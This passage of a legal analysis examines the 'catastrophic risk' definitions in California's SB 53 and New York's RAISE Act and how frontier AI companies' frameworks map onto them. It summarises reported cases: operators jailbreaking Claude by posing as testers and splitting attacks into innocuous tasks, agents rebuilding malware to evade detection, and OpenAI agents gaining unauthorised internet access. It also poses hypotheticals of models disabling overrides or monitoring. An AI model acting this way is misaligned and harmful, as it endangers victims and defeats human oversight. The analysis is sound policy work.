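The cost of restoring a damaged machine or a wiped database is an ordinary measure of property damage. Copied data is much harder to classify, because a hospital whose patient records have been stolen still has the records. A court would have to decide whether the hospital has lost property by losing control over who can read them.

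### Three real losses beside the billion-dollar threshold

None of the three events below involved a frontier model, so none would meet the conduct test, but they show how much the result of the size test depends on what one counts.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers around the world within hours. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars. Some of that was lost business, but NotPetya also destroyed data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. NotPetya would pass the one-billion-dollar threshold if the value of wiped data and the cost of restoring systems made up a little over a tenth of the White House figure.

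In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, stopped payments to hospitals and pharmacies for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put its own cost for 2024 at about 3.1 billion dollars, which included response costs and lost business but not the losses of hospitals. The ransom, about 22 million dollars, is clearly a loss of property but is far too small on its own. Late payments are harder to count as losses if the money eventually arrived. Whether the attack would pass the one-billion-dollar test depends on how much of the response cost went to restoring damaged systems.

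In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing the largest IT outage in history. Most of the machines worked again after a manual repair. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines reported about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in added expenses, mainly for customer reimbursements and crew costs. If other companies' losses resembled Delta's, very little of the $5.4 billion was damage to property, and the outage may fall below the one-billion-dollar threshold.

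Anyone applying the size test to a headline estimate of cyber losses should therefore first separate property losses from lost business. Few published estimates separate the two.

### Is it one incident?

The phrase "arising from a single incident" is ambiguous because it directly follows the property clause, with no comma, and could be read as modifying only property damage. On that reading, a risk of 51 deaths would count even if the deaths came in 51 unrelated events and involved none of the listed kinds of model conduct. California courts sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the nearest words before it, but not where that would defeat the statute's evident purpose, and here it would make the conduct test irrelevant to deaths. The Assembly committee's analysis removes most of the doubt because it lists the casualty and dollar figures and then requires that "such harm" arise from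 a single incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill dated 22 July 2026, copies the size test and adds a comma before "arising". The comma makes it clearer that the phrase after it applies to both the 50-person and billion-dollar figures, and a redraft of either state's definition should include it.

Harm may continue after the incident that caused it. If a group releases an engineered virus one morning and people die over the next eight months, all the deaths arise from that one release. Likewise, if a cyberattack causes a blackout, deaths in hospitals during the blackout arise from the cyberattack.

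It is harder to decide whether a coordinated attack is one incident or several. Courts have long faced a similar question in insurance cases, because policies often set limits "per occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the two planes were two occurrences, which would have doubled a limit of about 3.5 billion dollars. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, largely because some insurers' policy terms defined "occurrence" and others didn't. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't define "incident".

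If a group releases nerve agent in two railway stations on the same morning and kills 30 people in each, that could count as one incident with 60 deaths or two with 30 each. New York's highest court, in *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), considered how close events were in time and place and whether they belonged to one chain of causes. Under that approach, the two releases would probably count as one incident, but an identical attack in another country three months later would probably be a separate one.

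A model might carry out 2,000 separate frauds of 600,000 dollars each over a year, with no human supervision, for a total of 1.2 billion dollars. A court might call this one incident because a single model ran a single operation, and California insurance law offers some support for that. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a company had suffered more than 600 thefts of diesel fuel, and the appeal court held that thefts in one organised scheme could be a single occurrence under the company's insurance policy.

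But the history of SB 53 supports the opposite reading. The July 2025 text counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but the legislature deleted those words, and courts tend not to read deleted words back into a statute. SB 1047 was also looser. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes its dollar figure as covering damages "from related incidents". Under SB 53, the 2,000 frauds are probably 2,000 separate incidents, so the operation would fail the size test however large the total. If the model had instead broken into one payment company and emptied 2,000 accounts of 600,000 dollars each in a night, the loss would still be 1.2 billion dollars, but it would almost certainly be one incident.

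The single-incident rule matters most for crimes that a model can repeat with little effort. It also affects harms that build up slowly across society.

### A floor and no scale

Once a risk passes the threshold, the definition makes no further distinction by size. Compare two risks that a company might find in the same model:

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
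| Attack on a building | 1 in 4 | 60 | 15 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

Both are catastrophic risks if they are foreseeable and material. The pandemic's expected toll is more than 600 times higher, but the company must do the same for both: assess them, manage them under its framework and publish a summary. It can rank them in its framework, but the definition does not require this.

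A company might even argue that the definition excludes the pandemic. It would say that the definition already sets the size of the harm, so "material" must refer only to how likely the harm is, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is too small to be material. The wording allows this reading, but the result is perverse, because the company would have to report the building attack and could ignore the pandemic. The reading also abandons the approach of *Basic v. Levinson*, which weighs magnitude alongside probability. Both states' findings point towards *Basic* too, since they refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which makes little sense if scale stops mattering once a harm exceeds 50 victims.

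Still, the findings are not operative rules, and the reading remains possible until a court rejects it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill deals with scale in a separate provision, under which licensed independent bodies would check whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In making that judgment, the bodies would have to weigh the "probability and magnitude" of a model's risks and benefits. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the states' bare threshold. A state could go further by stating in the definition itself that materiality depends on both probability and severity.

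### Where the figures stand among other thresholds

Disaster and insurance law also use numerical thresholds, but for different purposes. Under the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the Treasury cannot certify an attack as terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments begin only if industry-wide losses exceed $200 million, and the programme has an annual cap of $100 billion. SB 53's billion-dollar threshold is well above both minimums, and SB 53 has no higher tier.

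The most familiar public use of a billion-dollar threshold is the list of weather disasters that NOAA, the US weather agency, kept until 2025. NOAA adjusted past losses for inflation and included business interruption. SB 53's threshold is not adjusted for inflation and probably excludes most lost business, so it is harder to meet in practice.

The study of global catastrophic risk uses a much higher threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), suggested that an event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage would. Ten million deaths is about 200,000 times the SB 53 threshold, so readers familiar with that literature may overestimate how severe a "catastrophic risk" must be under California law. The threshold in the UK government's National Risk Register (2023)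 lies between the two. The register's highest of five impact levels, "catastrophic", requires more than 1,000 deaths, while an event with 51 deaths falls in the middle level, "moderate". The register grades likelihood separately.

No source explains why the two states chose 50 people and one billion dollars. The committee's staff gave no reason, and neither did Wiener in his conversation with Frazier and colleagues. His example there of what the law should prevent was "a chemical weapon event caused by a large language model", which could easily kill 50 or fewer people. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14, depending on the count, and would meet the threshold only because serious injuries also count.

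## Applying the conduct test: weapons, autonomous crime and cyberattack, evading control

A harm of the required size counts only if it arises from an incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If engineers rely on a frontier model's calculations for a bridge, and the bridge collapses and kills 80 people, the collapse passes the size test but fails the conduct test, because giving faulty engineering advice is not one of these three kinds of conduct.

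Two published summaries omit all or part of this link between harm and conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any expert-level help with a chemical weapon would be a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon could hurt only two people. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* applies the list of conduct only to property damage. That reading is grammatically possible, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not share it.

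Neither the codified California text on Counsel Stack nor the bill from the New York State Senate defines "expert-level", "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "evading". New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so it could define these terms. The same words might then mean different things in the two states.

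### Expert-level help with a weapon

The weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. A model that explains how to spread a toxic powder can meet it even if the attackers already had the powder. The clause does not cover conventional weapons, so expert help in building a truck bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 would not count. Federal criminal law, by contrast, includes ordinary bombs in its definition of a "weapon of mass destruction".

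"Expert-level" could mean that the model supplies the help a specialist would supply, or that it enables an untrained person to do a specialist's work. The best experiment on the subject supports a different answer under each reading.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid,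 growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.759). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, though that result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. In an analysis designed after the results were in, the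 researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at success rates this low. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

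If "expert-level" describes the result, the trial is evidence that mid-2025 models did not satisfy the clause, at least for novices. If it describes the quality of the help, the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but in the DNA task the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

The quality reading fits the statute better, because "assistance" refers to what the model gives, while "materially contribute" separately covers whether that help makes a difference. On this reading, the trial is mainly evidence about contribution. It suggests that a mid-2025 model would have improved a novice's chances only modestly, which is relevant to whether the risk was material. But the clause is not limited to novices. A trained chemist stuck on one step may get much more out of the same model,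 because the chemist can ask precise questions and spot a wrong answer.

WDBO, an Orlando radio station, reported in 2026 that someone had asked Anthropic's model Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Whether a case like that meets the clause depends on how the model replied, because a request for help is not itself assistance.

### Information that is already public

Both laws exclude risk from information that is already publicly available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matters most for weapons, where a model usually contributes by supplying information.

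The exclusion clearly applies if a model repeats a published laboratory method. Suppose instead that the model combines public facts from 40 papers, resolves the contradictions between them and produces one working procedure that isn't itself public. A company could argue that the procedure is similar enough to the published material because a competent reader would have reached it too. The committee's staff saw this kind of synthesis as the difference between frontier models and search engines, which favours counting the combined procedure as new.

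The trial's internet group is close to the comparison that the exclusion calls for, but the trial compared people's success rather than pieces of information. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a model describes a technique that a YouTube video already demonstrates, the exclusion probably covers the description. But 60 percent of the participants with models also uploaded images for analysis, and no public source contains an answer about someone's own photograph, so that answer would be outside the exclusion even if it were useless.

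Conversely, a model that repeats only public information might help an attacker considerably by putting it in the right order and answering questions at any hour, and the exclusion would still remove that risk from the definition.

"Publicly accessible" is also undefined. It probably includes a paywalled journal article, since anyone can buy it. A chatbot's answer posted on a public forum is a harder case, because the forum is a source other than a foundation model but the text came from one. If the post counted, one leaked answer could take the same information out of the definition for every developer, which would defeat the purpose of excluding foundation models as sources.

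A model that orders chemicals or operates laboratory equipment for an attacker does more than output information, so the exclusion does not apply even if a public manual covers the same equipment.

### Cyberattacks and the four crimes

The autonomy clause covers a cyberattack, or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

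Definitions of "cyberattack" vary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes stealing controlled information. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, limits the term to operations expected to injure people or damage objects. A company should assume the wider meaning, because the clause does not require the attack itself to be destructive and the size test already excludes small harms.

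The list of crimes is short, and what is missing from it matters:

- **Accidents.** Murder generally requires malice, which in California includes knowingly endangering life with conscious disregard for the danger. If a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and 60 people die, the equivalent human act would be an accident or perhaps manslaughter, and neither is on the list.
- **Sabotage.** If a model flies drones into electrical transformers and causes two billion dollars of damage without hurting anyone, the equivalent crime is vandalism. The clause applies only if the sabotage is also a cyberattack.
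- **Persuasion.** California treats someone who knowingly encourages a murder as guilty of the murder. A model that talked a group of people into a massacre could therefore meet the clause if nobody was supervising the model.

Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and a model may not have one in the legal sense. The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" removes the need to prove that the model is capable of malice, but it doesn't specify what state of mind to give the hypothetical human. The most workable approach is to infer it from the evidence, as a court would with a human defendant. If a model wrote in its logs that opening a valve would kill people and then opened it, a human who did the same would probably be guilty of murder.

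### How much human direction is "meaningful"?

"Meaningful" is the hardest word to apply in the autonomy clause, as one case shows. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

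People and the model had different jobs at each stage:

1. A human operator entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses.
2. Claude wrote code to exploit a weakness and reported its findings. A person reviewed the report and approved the break-in.
3. Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what they opened. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.
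4. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A person approved what to take.

In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Outside security specialists have doubted that figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

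Anthropic's wording could support either answer to the oversight question. Its summary describes intrusions "with minimal human oversight", but a later heading describes "autonomous operations with human supervision".

A person can be in command while doing little of the work, as a ship's captain is. European data protection law, which has special rules for decisions made solely by machines, offers a better guide than the share of the work. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators advised that human oversight of a decision must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

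By that standard the operators' oversight was probably meaningful. They picked the targets, and the attack could not move to its most serious stages without their approval. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that did not work. The campaign therefore probably falls outside the autonomy clause, even if the 80 to 90 percent figure is right.

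The best counterargument is that human involvement took only a few minutes. If the operators approved whatever the model recommended, their approval was a formality. Anthropic describes no case in which an operator rejected a recommendation, but it does not claim that this never happened.

It makes more sense to apply the test to the conduct that leads to the harm than to split the campaign into pieces. Here that conduct was the theft of data, which a person approved. Claude worked for hours between two approvals with nobody watching, and those hours look unsupervised if they count as separate conduct. But almost any delegated task would then be unsupervised at some moment, and the word "meaningful" would have little effect.

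The campaign would probably fail the size test too, since Anthropic reported stolen information but no deaths or destroyed property. The same method could do more damage, though. The table uses a hypothetical attack on a power grid that kills 60 people, and varies only what people do.

| What people do | Does the autonomy clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Use the model to write and correct malware, then launch it themselves | No. People carry out the attack |
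| Choose the grid and approve the break-in and each later stage, as in the 2025 campaign | Probably not |
| Approve every stage within seconds, without reading the model's reports | Probably. The approval is a token gesture |
| Tell the model to attack any grid it can reach, then leave it running | Probably. An order at the start is not supervision of what follows |
| Give no such order, and do not notice when the model attacks the grid during another task | Yes |

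Every row of the table assumes the same 60 deaths, but a human-directed attack with heavy AI help can fall outside the clause. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered assistance with cyberattacks. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarizes the requirement as an "autonomous" attack, which is fair if the word includes attacks that a person orders and then leaves the model to carry out.

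Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the way of operating seen in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. People generally still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. In another case, involving suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours.

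The Russian case comes closer to meeting the conduct test than the 2025 campaign. The agents rebuilt the malware with no person in the loop, but that is preparation for a cyberattack, not the attack itself. The attacks included phishing, which tricks people into giving up access, and this was also automated. Whether the human role in those attacks was meaningful would depend on how often the operator looked at the results and could have stopped the next attack.

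Catastrophic risk concerns what may happen, so a developer must consider whether its model could carry out an attack without supervision, even if past attackers kept people in charge. If the 2025 campaign needed human approval only because its operators chose to require it, a future attacker could remove the approval steps. Claude's tendency to invent results was a better reason to doubt this risk than the operators' use of human approval, and Anthropic called it an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. A developer that relies on such a weakness needs to test for it again with each new model.

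### Evading control

The control clause applies when a frontier model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It lists no crimes and has no requirement about human oversight. It might cover a model that copies itself to an outside server, disables the software that monitors it or keeps running after an instruction to stop.

An ordinary malfunction is harder to classify. If a software fault makes a model ignore every command, its developer has lost control of it, but in everyday language the model has not evaded anything. The statutes support that distinction because they use the phrase "loss of control" in defining a critical safety incident, and courts usually assume that different words in a statute have different meanings. By contrast, a model that gets around a network restriction has evaded control, even if it did so to finish its task.

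The words "developer or user" mean that evading either one is enough. But the model itself must do the evading, which is a reason not to count jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign jailbroke Claude by posing as security testers. Claude was arguably outside its developer's control, but it was doing what its user wanted. Counting every jailbreak would also override the limits in the other two clauses. Most serious misuse starts with a user getting past safeguards, so help with a weapon would count even if it weren't expert-level, and an attack would count even under close human supervision.

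Evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if harm of the required size could follow. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that in 2026 OpenAI agents gained unauthorised internet access during an internal test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Conduct of that kind can satisfy the control clause without creating a risk of harm large enough to qualify.

When the harm is large enough, this clause covers events that the others miss. The model that runs a chemical plant, for example, might switch off its operator's override to keep production going, and an explosion might then kill 60 people. Even if the explosion is neither murder nor a cyberattack, it qualifies because it arises from an incident in which the model evaded its user's control. The literal text doesn't require the evasion to have caused the deaths, only that the deaths arise from an incident involving it.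 A court would probably want some connection between the two, because otherwise an unrelated attempt to avoid monitoring on the same day could make an ordinary industrial accident count as catastrophic.

### Lawful federal activity and other software

The exclusion for lawful federal activity lets companies work with the federal government without treating the government's lawful use of a model as a catastrophic risk. If a national laboratory uses a frontier model in its authorised work on nuclear warheads, the model may well be giving expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon. The exclusion takes that risk out of the definition, along with the risk of a lawful military cyber operation that runs without close human supervision.

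The exception for lawful federal government activity doesn't mention state, local or foreign governments, so the espionage group's links to the Chinese state would have made no difference. A federal agency's illegal use of a model also remains within the definition. Contractors are a harder case, because a private company may be carrying out the government's work or merely selling to it.

If a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful federal project, the exclusion for lawful federal activity is better read as not covering the escape, because the danger comes from the escape and nobody authorised it. A company could argue that the exclusion covers everything that follows from the project.

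The remaining exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The definition already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially, but that activity can include more than the model. Suppose a developer releases a model together with a tool for controlling industrial machinery, and hackers use a flaw in the tool to cause an explosion. Releasing the package may have contributed materially to the harm even if the model played no part. The exclusion makes clear that such harm does not count.

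A model can contribute materially to an attack even if it uses other people's tools and writes no new code. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software, such as network scanners and password crackers, rather than its own malware. Claude decided how to use those tools and interpreted what they found. In an unsupervised attack of the same kind, that work would be a material contribution.

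### A procedure for any scenario

The steps below apply the whole definition to one scenario at a time. Companies can use them for a risk they foresee, and the same order works for an event that has already happened.

1. **Check the model.** Confirm that it is a frontier model, counting the developer's later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations. If not, stop, except for a whistleblower claim in California.
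2. **Describe one incident.** Write down what the model does, what people do while it is doing it, and who gets hurt or loses property. If the scenario consists of many separate events, assess each one separately.
3. **Match the conduct.** Ask whether the weapons, autonomy or control clause applies. If none does, stop. If several do, keep them all, because an exclusion may remove only one.
4. **Apply the exclusions.** Remove any risk that comes from public information, from lawful federal activity, or from other software where the model did not materially contribute. Then check whether any risk remains without it.
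5. **Measure the harm.** Ask whether the deaths and serious injuries could exceed 50, or the property losses one billion dollars. Do not add casualties and dollars together.
6. **Judge the risk.** Ask whether it is foreseeable and material, and whether the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm. If the answer is yes, it is a catastrophic risk.

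If the result depends on an undefined word, the assessor should record which reading they used. As with "serious injury", the wider reading is usually safer.

The table applies the procedure to eight scenarios. Each assumes a frontier model and a risk that is foreseeable and material.

| Scenario | Conduct | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves a problem that has stopped a trained chemist from making a nerve agent, and 70 people could die. No public source has the solution | Weapons | Yes |
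| A model repeats a published method for the same nerve agent | Weapons | No. The information is public |
| A model gives expert help with a truck bomb that could kill 150 people | None | No |
| A criminal gang directs a ransomware attack, with a model writing the code, and destroys 1.5 billion dollars' worth of data | None | No |
| A model that nobody is supervising breaks into one payment company and steals 1.2 billion dollars | Autonomous cyberattack and theft | Yes |
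| A model switches off its operator's override at a chemical plant, and the resulting explosion could kill 60 people | Evading control | Yes |
| The same thing happens at a smaller plant, where the explosion could kill three people and cause 20 million dollars of damage | Evading control | No. The harm is too small |
| A national laboratory uses a model in lawful work on nuclear warheads | Weapons | No. It is lawful federal activity |

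## Turning the definition into capability tests inside AI companies

The definition of catastrophic risk describes a harm, but a company testing an unreleased model can only measure the model's abilities. Each large frontier developer therefore has to decide which abilities would make a harm of the statutory size foreseeable, which tests reveal them, and what results should trigger extra safeguards. The developer must describe its capability thresholds in its framework, but neither state prescribes a test, a passing score or a minimum level of caution.

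### From a test score to a threshold

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, staff write scenarios in which a model could lead to severe harm, and describe three tiers of ability each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. Before release, they run automated tests as proxies for these abilities. They decide beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached a new tier, and weigh the results alongside other evidence, such as outside evaluations and experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The company then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI calls its approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, "exploratory". It sets no tiers for this risk and relies mainly on safeguards such as monitoring after release.

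A low test score can help rule a tier out, but a high one does not prove that the model could perform the real task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks did not measurably help novices finish the work. OpenAI has dealt with this uncertainty by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI's tiers do not match the statutory wording exactly. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches tier 2 when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. The statute refers to "expert-level assistance" and does not limit it to novices. Tier 1 includes models that give experts "minor uplift" or step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. If a trained chemist needed that help to finish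 a nerve agent, the model could meet the statute's weapons clause while still in the lowest tier.

The tiers also mostly cover biology and chemistry, although the statute includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI points out that nuclear designs are classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to focus less on nuclear weapons, but they are weak when applied to devices that scatter radioactive material, which need no secret design. Contaminating a business district with one might cause more than a billion dollars of property damage without killing anyone.

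Tier 2 of OpenAI's cyber category includes automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The autonomy clause starts to matter at roughly that level, so a company relying on OpenAI's tiers should start its statutory analysis of cyberattacks at tier 2.

### What the five companies mean by severe harm

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents, a voluntary one with the company's own idea of catastrophe and another written for the law.

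The second version of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was still using this version when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, but it had begun a rewrite by then, so the figures may change. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document on 28 May 2026, it described the voluntary framework as the foundation of its approach.

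Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it is using the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate documents. For SB 53, it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

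*Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, lists the versions of Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's safety policies that were current in November 2025. All three predate Newsom's signature on SB 53. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

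| Document | Harm it is concerned with | Kinds of risk | Relation to the state definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Far higher figures |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident | Cyber, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Cites the figures but leaves out serious injuries |
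| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | Include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Declines to use it |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Catastrophic risk, for legal compliance | Cyber, CBRN, AI sabotage and loss of control | Written for SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) | "Severe harm", with no figure | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Predates the signed law |
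| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) | Large-scale, devastating harm, with no figure | Cyber, chemical and biological | Predates the signed law |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Malicious use, loss of control | Predates the signed law |

Meta's 2025 text would probably not have satisfied SB 53 by itself, because it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and models that evade control. Companies have since revised their documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits all five with publishing fuller frameworks, but says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

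OpenAI's legal document gives the threshold as "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries, which could matter. An attack like the 1995 Tokyo one, which injured far more people than it killed, would fall below OpenAI's figure but could still meet the statutory threshold. The mistake probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm and states elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as defined in SB 53. But an employee who relied on the figure alone could wrongly conclude that such an attack falls outside the statutory definition.

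### When a company's bar is higher than the legal one

OpenAI's voluntary threshold is at least about 40 times the statutory one for people harmed and 200 times for dollar damage. Its definition is broader in other respects, because it counts economic damage, which would include the lost business that the state definition probably excludes, and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. OpenAI says it set the figures high to give the gravest risks the most attention, and that its safety measures also address many smaller harms.

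A company may set its own threshold for internal use, but its legal duties follow the statute. If tests showed that a model could break into a payment company unsupervised and steal $1.2 billion, the loss would be well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm but above the state threshold, so OpenAI would have to assess and manage the risk under SB 53. A company whose only framework started at thousands of deaths would have no procedure for such a theft, and the Attorney General could argue that the framework failed to cover what the law requires.

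The gap is smaller in practice than the ratios suggest, because capability thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how many people would die. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen crosses OpenAI's biological threshold whether the likely death toll is 60 or 60,000. The gap matters more when the smaller harm takes less skill. Poisoning one building is easier than poisoning a city, so a test designed around the city may miss a model that could help with the building. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is also based on large-scale harm, since it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. Its lower threshold for known weapons includes no such comparison.

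Keeping two documents also affects which promises the state can enforce. The Attorney General can penalise a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly identified which document that is. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic put its detailed promises in the voluntary policy and wrote a much less detailed legal one, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that files complaints against these companies, but the argument about the two documents does not depend on the group's motives. OpenAI's legal document has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and names no specific safeguards for any tier.

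### One model from test to disclosure

GPT-6 Astra is a public example of these stages. On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the unreleased model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead.

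OpenAI then ran further evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, says that Astra, if equipped for the task, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against many well-defended targets "without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards.

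A Critical designation does not by itself establish catastrophic risk. The autonomy clause requires the model to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, and finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it are only preparation. A person who approves each stage without guiding each step may still be supervising. To apply the definition, OpenAI also has to show that someone could start the model on an attack and leave it running, and that the attack could destroy or steal more than a billion dollars' worth of property. Both are plausible for a model with these abilities, given how much data NotPetya wiped in 2017 though it was far less sophisticated. Safeguards then affect whether the risk is still material, so a company can report that a model has a dangerous ability and also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable with access restricted and use monitored.

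The legal disclosures have a separate timetable from the blog posts. Companies send Cal OES any assessment of risk from internal use in the confidential summaries, and they must publish the transparency report by the day they release the model. OpenAI calls this report a Safety and Security Model Report and also publishes details in a system card.

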